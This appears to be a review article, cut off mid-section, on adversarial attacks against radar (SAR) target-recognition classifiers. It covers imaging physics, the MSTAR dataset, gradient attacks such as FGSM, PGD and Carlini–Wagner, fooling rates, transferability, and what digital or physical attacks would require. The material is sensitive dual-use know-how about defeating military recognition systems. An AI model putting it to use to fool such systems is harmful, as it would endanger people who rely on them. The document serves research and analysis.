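# Adversarial attacks on automatic target recognition in synthetic aperture radar images

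## How does a radar target classifier work, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving radar on an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses, records their echoes along its path and combines them into an image of the ground. The radar supplies its own illumination, and its waves pass through cloud and smoke, so it works at night and in bad weather. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) counts 48 SAR satellites in the fleet of the commercial operator ICEYE and 7 in that of its competitor Capella Space as of June 2025.

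People find SAR images hard to interpret. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark patch, and the cluster changes when the radar's direction changes by a few degrees. Analysts with many images and little time therefore use automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and classifies objects in sensor data. Over the past decade, deep neural networks have replaced older statistical methods because they label the standard test images more accurately.

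A small, carefully calculated change to the input can make a neural network output the wrong label, a weakness researchers first studied on ordinary photographs. An adversarial attack deliberately uses such a change. Against a SAR classifier, an attacker might alter the pixels of the finished image, put metal reflectors in the scene before the radar passes, or send or modulate radio signals so that the radar records false echoes. Research on reflectors and signals has so far stayed in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has validated such an attack end to end with a radar in flight, although the literature routinely calls these attacks "physical".

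### How echoes become an image

A SAR image has two axes. Range is distance from the radar, and cross-range (or azimuth) is position along the direction of flight.

Range comes from timing. A pulse travels to an object at distance $r$ and back in a time $\tau = 2r/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. An object 4,500 m away returns its echo after 30 microseconds, and one a metre farther off returns its echo 6.7 nanoseconds later. How close two objects can lie before their echoes merge depends on the bandwidth $B$, the span of frequencies in the pulse. A receiver can separate two echoes whose delays differ by about $1/B$, and because the pulse covers the distance twice, the range resolution is

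$$\Delta r = \frac{c}{2B}.$$

Most research on attacks against SAR classifiers uses images from one radar, which Sandia National Laboratories flew in the 1990s for the US military's Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. The radar's bandwidth was 591 MHz, which gives a range resolution of $3\times10^8 / (2 \times 591\times10^6)$, or about 0.25 m.

MSTAR's resolution is usually given as 0.3 m, or one foot, rather than 0.254 m, and the difference comes from a processing step called windowing. A single bright point appears in a radar image as a peak with weaker ripples on either side, called sidelobes, which can hide faint objects nearby. Windowing suppresses the sidelobes by giving less weight to the edges of the frequency band, but it also widens the peak. *ICEYE microsatellite SAR constellation status update* (2021) describes the same trade-off on a current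 satellite, where 300 MHz of bandwidth gives a resolution of 0.5 m at best and windowing makes it somewhat coarser. For MSTAR, widening the peak by about a fifth would take the resolution from 0.254 m to one foot.

The pulse can be long. In the simulation that Lemeire and colleagues built to imitate the MSTAR radar, each pulse lasts 5 microseconds and is 1,500 m long. At a constant frequency, such a pulse could separate only objects at least 750 m apart. The simulated radar instead sweeps the frequency steadily during the pulse (a chirp). The processor then compares each echo with a copy of the sweep, which compresses the echo into a spike about $1/B$ wide.

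Cross-range is harder. At 9.6 GHz, the MSTAR radar's centre frequency, the wavelength $\lambda$ is 3.1 cm, and an antenna one metre wide would spread its beam over roughly 140 m at a distance of 4,500 m. No timing trick separates two objects at the same distance inside that beam. The flight does. *An Overview of Advances in Signal Processing Techniques* (2022) explains this through the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of an echo from something that approaches or recedes. As the radar flies past, its line of sight turns, and relative to the radar the scene appears to rotate at some rate $\omega$. A point at cross-range distance $x$ from the line of sight then has an apparent velocity of $\omega x$ towards or away from the radar, and so a Doppler shift of $2\omega x/\lambda$. Two points at the same range but different $x$ differ in frequency. The longer the radar observes, the finer the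 frequencies that the processor can separate, and the resolution comes out as

$$\Delta x = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\Delta\theta},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total angle through which the line of sight turned. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, took 0.051 radians (just under 3 degrees) from the MSTAR files. This gives 0.31 m before windowing and corresponds to some 230 m of flight at a distance of 4,500 m. Those 230 m are the "synthetic aperture": the processor treats the positions along the path as parts of one very long antenna.

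The same process can be described in terms of phase, which later attacks exploit. After the round trip, an echo's phase has advanced by $4\pi r/\lambda$, a full turn for every 1.6 cm of change in distance. As the radar moves, its distance to each point on the ground changes slightly differently, so each point produces its own sequence of phases. The demodulated recording of all the echoes, which *Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Formation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) calls the phase history, is the input to an image formation algorithm. To fill one pixel, the algorithm works out the phases that a reflector at that spot would have produced, removes them from the data and sums the results. In this coherent addition, contributions from a reflector at that spot reinforce each other, while those from elsewhere mostly cancel. Back projection does this pixel by pixel. The range-Doppler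 algorithm, which Lemeire and colleagues assume for MSTAR, uses Fourier transforms to reach nearly the same result faster.

Each pixel in the complex image has a magnitude and a phase, but classifiers in this literature mostly use only the magnitude. The process that produces the complex image is linear, so the image of a tank and a reflector together is the sum of their separate images, ignoring echoes that bounce between them. Magnitudes do not add this way. If a pixel has a return of magnitude 1 and a new object adds one of magnitude 0.5, the resulting magnitude can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the two phases. An attacker can therefore make a pixel darker by adding metal to the scene.

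### Speckle, layover and shadow

Coherent addition also happens within a single pixel. A patch of grass 0.3 m across holds many blades, stems and clods, each of which returns a weak echo with its own phase. These echoes reinforce each other in some patches and cancel in others, so a uniform field looks grainy in the image. This grain is called speckle. In the usual statistical model, the intensity (the squared magnitude) of such a patch has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Engineers commonly treat speckle as multiplicative noise, as Fabbrini does in *Linear Feature Extraction from High-Resolution SAR Images*, meaning that the grain grows in proportion to the brightness of the surface. Unlike noise from the receiver, speckle would be the same on a second flight along exactly the same path over an unchanged field, but a flight from a different direction would give a different pattern.

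Height causes two further effects, one of which is layover. *Doppler Synthetic Aperture Radar Interferometry* (2017) describes the geometry. The radar measures range, which puts an object somewhere on a sphere, and Doppler shift, which puts it somewhere on a cone. The processor places the object where these surfaces meet an assumed ground level, so an object above that level appears in the wrong place. The radar looks down from one side, so the top of a vehicle is nearer to it than the ground beneath and leans towards it in the image. On flat ground, a point at height $h$ shifts by $h\tan\delta$, where $\delta$ is the depression angle, the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal. The top of a vehicle 2.4 m tall shifts by 0.6 m, or about two resolution cells, at 15 degrees and by 2.4 m at 45 degrees.

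The other effect is shadow. The radar does not illuminate the ground behind the vehicle, so that ground returns no signal, as ESA (2021) notes for steep slopes that face away from a radar, and the image there holds only receiver noise. The shadow's length is $h/\tan\delta$, so the same 2.4 m vehicle casts a shadow of 9.0 m at 15 degrees and 7.9 m at 17 degrees. At these low angles the shadow is longer than most of the vehicles, and its outline gives information about their height and shape that the bright pixels do not.

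### From a scene to a label

*SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* defines ATR as covering both the detection and classification of targets. Traditional systems do this in stages. A detector first scans a scene that may cover many square kilometres and flags pixels much brighter than their surroundings, usually by comparing each pixel with the statistics of a ring of clutter (the radar return from ground, vegetation or sea) around it. A discriminator then discards flagged spots whose size or shape does not suit a vehicle. The classifier receives the remaining spots as small cut-out images, called chips, and assigns each a type. Some newer systems use one network for the whole job.

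Nearly all the attacks that follow concern only the classifier, because MSTAR consists of chips with a vehicle already roughly in the middle. Experiments on these chips assume that detection has succeeded. A reflector beside a tank might fool the classifier but also make the tank easier to detect, and these experiments cannot measure the second effect.

The classifiers are mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, small grids of numbers that slide across the image and produce at each position a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer outputs one score per class, $z_1$ to $z_{10}$ for MSTAR's ten vehicles, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

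$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the network's filter weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$ over many labelled images, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. The loss is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

AConvNet is the network that researchers attack most often. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* presented it as a way to reduce overfitting, because a standard network trained on a few thousand radar images fitted them closely but did badly on new ones. AConvNet has no fully connected layers, where every input links to every output and where older image networks have most of their weights. It has five convolutional layers with 16, 32, 64, 128 and 10 filters, measuring 5×5, 5×5, 6×6, 5×5 and 3×3 pixels. After each of the first three layers,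 a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 block. The network reduces an 88×88-pixel input to a single position with ten values, which are the scores. It has 303,498 weights, which is few for an image network.

Attack studies usually also include several general-purpose networks designed for photographs. The table lists the network sizes that Peng and colleagues report, and the accuracy on unattacked MSTAR images in their experiments and in those of Lemeire and colleagues.

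| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, Peng and colleagues | Accuracy, Lemeire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0.30 million | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 0.73 million | 97.1% | – |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.26 million | 96.9% | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.24 million | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 6.96 million | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| AlexNet | 58.3 million | 96.3% | 99.7% |
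| VGG11 | 129 million | 98.1% | – |

Larger networks are not much more accurate here. VGG11 has more than 400 times as many parameters as AConvNet and the same accuracy. The figures in the last column are consistently higher, probably in part because the two groups divided the data differently.

### The MSTAR images

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) funded the MSTAR programme, and AFRL's *Available Data* page still lists its dataset. The radar operated at 9.6 GHz, in the X band, and used spotlight mode, which keeps the beam on one patch of ground while the aircraft passes. It transmitted and received only horizontally polarised waves (HH), so each image has a single channel, like a black-and-white photograph. The images measure 128×128 pixels and show each vehicle from all 360 degrees, at intervals of about one degree.

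Researchers mostly train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. The training and test counts in the table below come from Peng and colleagues. Lemeire and colleagues add the images from steeper angles, which exist for only three of the vehicles.

| Class | Vehicle | 17° (training) | 15° (test) | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled artillery | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 |
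| BMP-2 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 195 | – | – |
| BRDM-2 | armoured personnel carrier | 298 | 274 | 420 | 423 |
| BTR-60 | armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 | – | – |
| BTR-70 | armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 | – | – |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 | – | – |
| T-62 | tank | 299 | 273 | – | – |
| T-72 | tank | 232 | 196 | – | – |
| ZIL-131 | truck | 299 | 274 | – | – |
| ZSU-234 | air defence gun | 299 | 274 | 406 | 422 |
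| Total | | 2,747 | 2,425 | 1,114 | 1,148 |

The standard test is easy, which partly explains accuracies near 99 percent. Each class in the 17-degree and 15-degree columns is a single vehicle with one serial number. Lemeire and colleagues point out that all the images of a class show the same physical scene, so a test image shows the same vehicle and ground as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower. Some ATR methods classify the images well even with the target hidden, which suggests that the background contains information about the class.

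### What an adversarial example is

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true class and $F$ for the classifier. Peng and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image $x + \delta$ for which

$$F(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{while} \quad D(x, x+\delta) \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $D$ measures how far the altered image lies from the original and $\epsilon$ is the limit that the experimenter sets. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can fool a tank classifier by replacing the picture of a tank with a picture of a truck.

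The size of the perturbation $\delta$ is usually measured with one of three norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a limit on it limits the perturbation's total energy. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of changed pixels, however much each one changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03 lets an attacker change every pixel of an 88×88 image by 3 percent of full scale, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.03 × 88, or 2.6. An $\ell_0$ limit of 20 lets the attacker turn 20 pixels from black to white. Researchers chose these limits for photographs to approximate what a person would fail to notice. That rationale is weaker for radar images, which, as Lemeire and colleagues observe, human viewers struggle with anyway.

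Attackers find $\delta$ with the same kind of gradient calculation used in training. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel (the gradient $\nabla_x L$), and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. For a small $\delta$ the loss is roughly $L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L$. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest possible increase comes from moving every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so

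$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The loss then rises by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels, so tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect. An 88×88 image has 7,744 pixels. If the gradient averages only 0.01 per pixel in absolute value, a step of 0.03 raises the loss by about 0.03 × 7,744 × 0.01 = 2.3, which cuts the probability of the true class to about a tenth of its original value.

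That calculation treats the network as if it were linear near $x$, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection, which clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and keeps all values between 0 and 1. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure started from the original image. For an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker drops the sign function and divides the gradient by its length.

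DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also recur in the radar literature, search for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change in advance. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and computes the shortest route across it. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that falls as the image gets closer to being misclassified.

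All of these formulas let the attacker set pixel values directly. An attacker limited to metal reflectors and transmitters cannot do this, because a reflector on the ground produces a peak with sidelobes, and the peak's position and strength depend on the reflector's size and orientation. The attacker still tries to raise the loss, but adjusts physical quantities, such as the reflectors' coordinates, instead of pixels.

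### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The formulas above are untargeted, since they raise the loss for the true class and leave open which class takes its place. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label $t$, and the attacker moves the pixels so as to lower the loss for $t$:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},t)\big)\Big),$$

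with $t$ in brackets counting the steps as before. Targeted attacks are harder and tend to succeed less often within the same limit. The distinction has practical weight in this field. An untargeted attack that makes a T-72 come out as a T-62 counts as a full success in the statistics, yet an analyst would still be looking at a tank.

Computing a network's gradients requires access to its weights. An attacker who has the weights works in the white-box setting, and one who does not works in the black-box setting. A black-box attacker can query the network with many inputs and observe the outputs, or train a separate model, called a surrogate, and hope that a perturbation that fools it also fools the real network. Transferability is how well a perturbation works on models other than the one it was made on. Querying is unlikely to be an option against a military radar, because its owner does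 not offer the classifier to the public.

With radar, what the attacker knows about the sensor and its position also matters. Lemeire and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier (an assumption they later drop) and the radar's technical specifications, but not the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar will view the target. They stress this because earlier simulated attacks with reflectors had assumed that the attacker knew the angle and could point every reflector at the radar. So an attack may be called "black-box" or "white-box" whether or not it assumes that the attacker knows the radar's flight path.

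### Fooling rates, and why they resist comparison

Studies report the success of an attack as a fooling rate, or attack success rate. Peng and colleagues compute it as the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{FR}_{\text{Peng}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Lemeire and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack:

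$$\text{FR}_{\text{Lemeire}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } F(x_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i) = y_i\big]}.$$

If a classifier gets 960 of 1,000 images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 480 of those while the other 40 stay wrong, the first formula gives 52 percent and the second gives 50 percent. With no attack, the first gives 4 percent and the second gives zero.

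Peng and colleagues avoid this gap by testing on 1,000 images, 100 from each class, that all eight of their networks classify correctly before the attack. The two formulas agree on such a set. However, images that all eight networks classify correctly are likely to be easy ones, so they may be slightly harder to attack than the full set. Lemeire and colleagues keep every correctly classified image, compute the rate separately for each class and average over the ten classes. Their classes range from 428 to 1,415 images, so this average can differ from the share of all images fooled.

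To cover every direction densely enough, Lemeire and colleagues include images from the classifier's training set, while Peng and colleagues use only the 15-degree test images. A network tends to be more confident on images from its training set, which might make it harder to fool with them, but nobody can tell from the published averages how much this changes the result.

Peng and colleagues report an average fooling rate of 87.2 percent with three simulated scatterers, and Lemeire and colleagues report 69.1 percent with four simulated reflectors. These rates do not show that the older attack, by Peng and colleagues, is stronger, mainly because the two attacks must achieve different things. The 87.2 percent is an average over eight networks, for an attack that designs a new set of scatterers for each image and tries 100 candidate sets at a time. The 69.1 percent is for AConvNet alone, with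 one fixed arrangement per vehicle that has to work from all directions and at every depression angle in the data. Peng and colleagues also allow a scatterer to be as bright as the brightest point of the target, whereas Lemeire and colleagues scale a reflector's peak to half the average maximum.

The two studies also use different image scales. The settings of Peng and colleagues imply that neighbouring pixels are about 0.17 m apart in range and 0.20 m in cross-range, finer than the resolution, while Lemeire and colleagues list a spacing of 0.3 m in both directions. A point ten pixels from the edge of a tank would be about 2 m away in the first simulation and 3 m in the second.

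## Do ordinary image attacks fool radar classifiers?

Ordinary image attacks can fool radar classifiers if the attacker can alter the image before the classifier receives it. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups applied attacks designed for photographs to radar images, almost unchanged, and made accurate classifiers fail on most of the images.

Research on these attacks in remote sensing began with optical images taken from aircraft and satellites. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) credits Czaja and colleagues with the first adversarial examples on remote sensing data, in 2018. Czaja's group named viewing geometry and changes in a scene over time as obstacles to using such attacks in the physical world. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then ran several attacks on networks trained to label aerial scenes, in *Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image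 Recognition* (2019). In their opening example, the attack changed a network's label from airplane, with 99.81 percent confidence, to beach, with 99.87 percent confidence.

Research on attacking radar classifiers followed in 2020. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and Mao, 2024) cites two papers from that year by Huang and colleagues, one on SAR target images and the other on range profiles, which are one-dimensional plots of echo strength against distance. In the same year, *The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN* used gradient-based, boundary-based and black-box attacks on networks that identify ships.

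Chen, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest of the early tests in *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*. They trained eight networks on each of six datasets and attacked them with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Four of the datasets were optical. The other two were radar datasets, MSTAR and a set of land scenes from the European satellite Sentinel-1. The fooling rates exceeded 98 percent across all 48 combinations of network and dataset.

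DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no fixed limit on the perturbation and should nearly always succeed, so a rate of 98 percent is not very surprising. The size of the change they needed, which the study also measured as an $\ell_2$ distance, is more informative. On optical data, the problem was less serious where the images held richer information, but the two radar datasets did not follow this pattern.

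In *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) attacked a graph neural network, which treats its input as a set of linked nodes and updates each node from its neighbours. The network classified 99.09 percent of the 2,425 MSTAR test images correctly. The researchers then applied FGSM under a fixed limit, changing each pixel by less than 3/255 of full scale, which is under three grey levels in an 8-bit image. Accuracy fell to 11.79 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten classes. The study applied an old attack to a new type of network, and the result suggests that the weakness does not depend on convolution.

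These attacks required no knowledge of radar. *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based SAR ATR Algorithm* (2021) used the widest range of methods, with seven kinds of perturbation for every test image in two public SAR datasets, but those perturbations were also generic.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack and its faster versions

Carlini and Wagner published their attack in 2017. For an untargeted attack with an $\ell_2$ measure of size, it solves

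$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(z_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} z_k(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $z_k$ are the network's scores before softmax. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive as long as the true class $y$ has the highest score. If the true class scores 9 and the runner-up 4, then $f = 5$, and the optimiser gains by closing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches zero when the runner-up draws level, and from then on the optimiser gains only by shrinking $\delta$. A larger $\kappa$ makes it continue until the wrong class leads by that margin.

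The attack works on scores because the gradient can nearly vanish when it is computed through the probabilities. When the true class's score leads by 20, softmax gives that class a probability within a few billionths of one, and the cross-entropy loss is almost flat. The difference between two scores does not flatten in this way.

The attacker has to tune the constant $c$ for each image, because the label does not change if $c$ is too small and the perturbation is bigger than necessary if $c$ is too large. This means running a full optimisation for each value tried. With nine values and 1,000 steps for each, one image requires 9,000 forward and backward passes through the network, and the MSTAR test set requires about 22 million.

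Du and colleagues tried to remove this cost, first in a generator based on a network type called U-Net (2021) and then in an algorithm they named Fast C&W (2022). As Peng and colleagues describe the second, generative models learn the mapping from original images to adversarial examples. In outline, the attacker trains a second network $G$ with weights $\phi$ to minimise the same two terms, averaged over many images:

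$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\|G_\phi(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2 + c\,f\big(G_\phi(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The slow optimisation then happens once, during training. After that, the attacker needs only one pass through $G$ for each new image, and no gradients from the classifier.

A U-Net suits this job because it can easily return an image almost identical to its input. It compresses the image into a small set of features and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail straight across. Du and Zhang combined it with a generative adversarial network, in which a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

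Because one set of weights has to serve every image, a generator's perturbation will usually be somewhat larger than the one a full search would have found, and on some images it will fail. Its speed is an advantage only over Carlini–Wagner, since FGSM already needs just one gradient.

### Are more complex networks easier to fool?

Li, Huang and colleagues tested the FGSM and BIM attacks on SAR classifiers in 2021 and, according to Peng and colleagues, concluded that a network's vulnerability is proportional to its complexity. If this were true, designers could make a classifier less vulnerable without losing accuracy by choosing a smaller network, since AConvNet matches VGG11 in accuracy with a tiny fraction of its weights.

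The tests by Peng and colleagues do not support the idea that more complex networks are easier to fool, if complexity means the number of weights. Attacks with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_0$ limits fooled DenseNet121 and ShuffleNetV2 far more often than VGG11, which has the most weights of the four, and AConvNet, which has the fewest. Depth fits the results better, since AConvNet has 5 layers and VGG11 has 11, while ShuffleNetV2 has about 50 and DenseNet121 has 121. But only the two deep networks have connections that skip layers, and four networks are too few to tell which difference matters.

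Experiments on optical images suggest the opposite. Xu and colleagues summarise experiments in which adversarial examples made on AlexNet, an early eight-layer network, reduced the accuracy of deeper networks by varying amounts, and deep networks resisted better than shallow ones. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024), which hides the perturbation in simulated cloud, also found that AlexNet was the easiest network to fool with examples made on other networks. These examples fooled it 79.32 percent of the time on average on a dataset of 45 scene types. AlexNet has few layers but 58 million weights, so the claim can't be tested until "complexity" is defined.

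These optical experiments also used perturbations made on another network. A network can resist those and still fail when the attacker has access to its weights. The proportional rule has not held up, but a weaker version about depth is still an open question for radar images.

### Why the wrong answers cluster

Chen, Zhu and colleagues found in 2019 that misclassified images of one scene type mostly received the labels of a few other types with similar features inside the network. They called this attack selectivity. Chen, Xu and colleagues then found the same pattern across their radar and optical datasets, and it varied little with the type of network or attack. Peng and colleagues also describe the misclassified MSTAR classes as highly clustered across models and attacks.

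This finding has a simple geometric explanation. For small changes, the distance from an image to the boundary between its true class $y$ and another class $k$ is roughly

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_2}.$$

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and the easiest one to reach is the class with the smallest $d_k$. Two networks trained on the same images will often treat the same classes as similar, and so confuse the same classes. In MSTAR, the background also carries information about the class, so two classes could be close partly because their vehicles stood on similar ground.

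Later optical work also found that errors cluster, though not always for the same reason. *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* (2022) added a single pattern to every image. On the network VGG19, this sent over 88 percent of a 38-class validation set into three classes, compared with about 8 percent under an even spread. But one fixed pattern pushes every image in much the same direction, so it would produce clusters even if the original classes had nothing in common with the final ones. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which adds simulated fog to aerial images, is closer to the original claim because the errors tend to fall into related scene categories.

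Of the early findings, this one has the best support. It also means that an untargeted attack is likely to make a classifier mistake a target for a similar one, such as a T-72 for a T-62. This may help defenders detect attacks. Xu and colleagues describe a detector, also from Chen's group, that compares a network's confidence with a separate threshold for each class.

### Do SAR attacks transfer better than optical ones?

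Chen, Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial examples made from SAR images fooled models at an average rate of 76.01 percent. Xu and colleagues took this to mean that SAR examples transfer between networks better than optical ones, and that SAR classifiers are therefore easier to attack.

*MAS-PD* reports much lower figures. It used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and weigh every patch against the others, to test four traditional attacks on MSTAR as baselines for a new method. The table compares its results with those from optical images.

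| Study | Images | Attack | Success on networks other than the one attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | SAR: vehicles and land scenes | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | 76% on average |
| *MAS-PD* | SAR: MSTAR | four traditional attacks | no more than 50% on average for transformers, under 40% for convolutional networks |
| *Universal adversarial perturbation for remote sensing images* | optical | one pattern for all images | 72–93%, depending on the pair of networks |
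| *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* | optical | simulated cloud | 30–56% for pairs of similar networks with different depths |

The radar figure of 76 percent falls within the optical range of 30 to 93 percent, so the attack and the choice of networks matter at least as much as the sensor. *MAS-PD* does not clearly refute the earlier study either. Its examples came from transformers, while the earlier study used convolutional networks, and authors seldom tune a baseline as hard as their own method.

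Attacks may transfer well between networks on MSTAR because the networks are all trained on the same 2,747 images. Networks trained on the same ten vehicles and the same patches of ground are likely to rely on the same features, including accidental ones. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on other data might transfer much worse, so it remains unproven that radar itself makes attacks transfer better. Later methods for improving transfer start from this problem.

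### What a change to every pixel would require

The attacks described so far edit pixel values directly. To produce the same values with a real radar, something in the scene would have to change each pixel by the right amount, and an ordinary FGSM perturbation would require this across the whole image at once. An 88×88 chip covers roughly 18 by 18 m of ground, and the perturbation brightens some of its 7,744 pixels and darkens others, often right next to each other.

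A physical object cannot change one pixel independently of its neighbors. A reflector appears as a peak with sidelobes, and because the pixels lie closer together than the radar's resolution, it brightens several of them together. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference by showing pixel perturbations next to the responses of real scattering structures.

Lowering a pixel's magnitude is harder still. To reduce it from 0.30 to 0.27, a new object must return an echo of magnitude 0.03 exactly out of phase with the existing echo. If the phase is wrong by a quarter turn, the pixel instead gets very slightly brighter, with magnitude $\sqrt{0.30^2+0.03^2}$, or 0.3015. A full turn of phase corresponds to 1.6 cm of distance, so keeping the phase within ten degrees means placing the object to within about 0.4 mm along the line of sight. The attacker would need this precision in thousands of places,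 some of them in loose grass.

The attack also changes the pixels in the vehicle's shadow, where nothing on the ground can return an echo.

Some researchers have tried to narrow the region an attack can change. *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* confines the perturbation to the target, its shadow, the speckle, or the target and shadow together, on eight MSTAR networks. Limiting where the changes fall brings the attack closer to a physical one, but each pixel inside the permitted region can still change freely. Ruan and colleagues class existing methods of making SAR adversarial examples as digital because they operate on two-dimensional images. Even if an attacker could build a scene that produced these changes, noise and filtering can easily disrupt small pixel changes, and the radar's own processing may apply such filtering.

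### What access a digital attack needs

An attacker therefore has to add this kind of perturbation after the radar has formed the image. The data go through recording, image formation, conversion to magnitude, detection, cropping and rescaling before they reach the network. FGSM computes its change for the network's input, after all these steps. An attacker who alters the image earlier must know how the later steps will crop and rescale it, or the change will no longer match what the network receives.

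The attacker also needs the particular image, because the perturbation is calculated from it. That image does not exist until the radar has flown past, and its speckle depends on the exact path. So the attacker must get the file, compute the perturbation and write the altered image back before the classifier runs. Computing the perturbation requires either the classifier's weights or a good surrogate model.

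Peng and colleagues say a digital attack works directly against a classifier with an online interface, because users submit their own images. A military classifier is closed to outsiders and may run on the aircraft or at a ground station that receives the data over the operator's own links. Commercial SAR images are sent as files from provider to customer, so someone could conceivably tamper with them on the way.

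But someone with write access to the files has simpler options. He could delete the vehicle from the image, paste in a different one, or change the reported label if he can reach the output as well. A nearly invisible perturbation is worth using only if somebody checks the images against the labels, or if the attacker wants to use the same access again later. A fast generator like Du's would be useful to this intruder, who has to alter images as they arrive and cannot wait for thousands of optimisation steps on each one.

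## How do attacks use speckle, phase and the sparseness of radar images?

The generic attacks work on any grid of numbers. In about 2022, researchers began to design attacks that use the properties of radar images. Nearly all of these attacks still edit a finished image, and some simplify the physics in ways that change what their results mean.

### Redrawing the speckle

In the multiplicative model of speckle, the intensity of a pixel is a product,

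$$I = s \times n,$$

where $s$ is the underlying reflectivity of the ground and $n$ is a random factor with a mean of one. In a single-look image, which the processor forms without averaging several looks at the scene, $n$ follows the exponential distribution $p(n) = e^{-n}$. A field with $s = 0.04$ everywhere will then have an intensity below 0.02 in about 39 percent of its pixels and above 0.08 in about 14 percent.

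The MSTAR training set has roughly one image of each vehicle from each direction, so a network trains on only one draw of the speckle $n$ per view. In *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that networks learn features of this speckle and that these features are fragile. An attacker who follows one network's gradient will partly exploit how that network fitted the speckle. Another network will have fitted it differently, so the perturbation may not fool it.

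Peng's group designed the speckle-variant attack (2022) to remove this dependence. It is an iterative gradient attack, like PGD, except that the attacker changes the speckle pattern at every step before computing the gradient. In effect the attacker maximises an average over noise patterns,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_n\big[L(T_n(x+\delta),\,y)\big],$$

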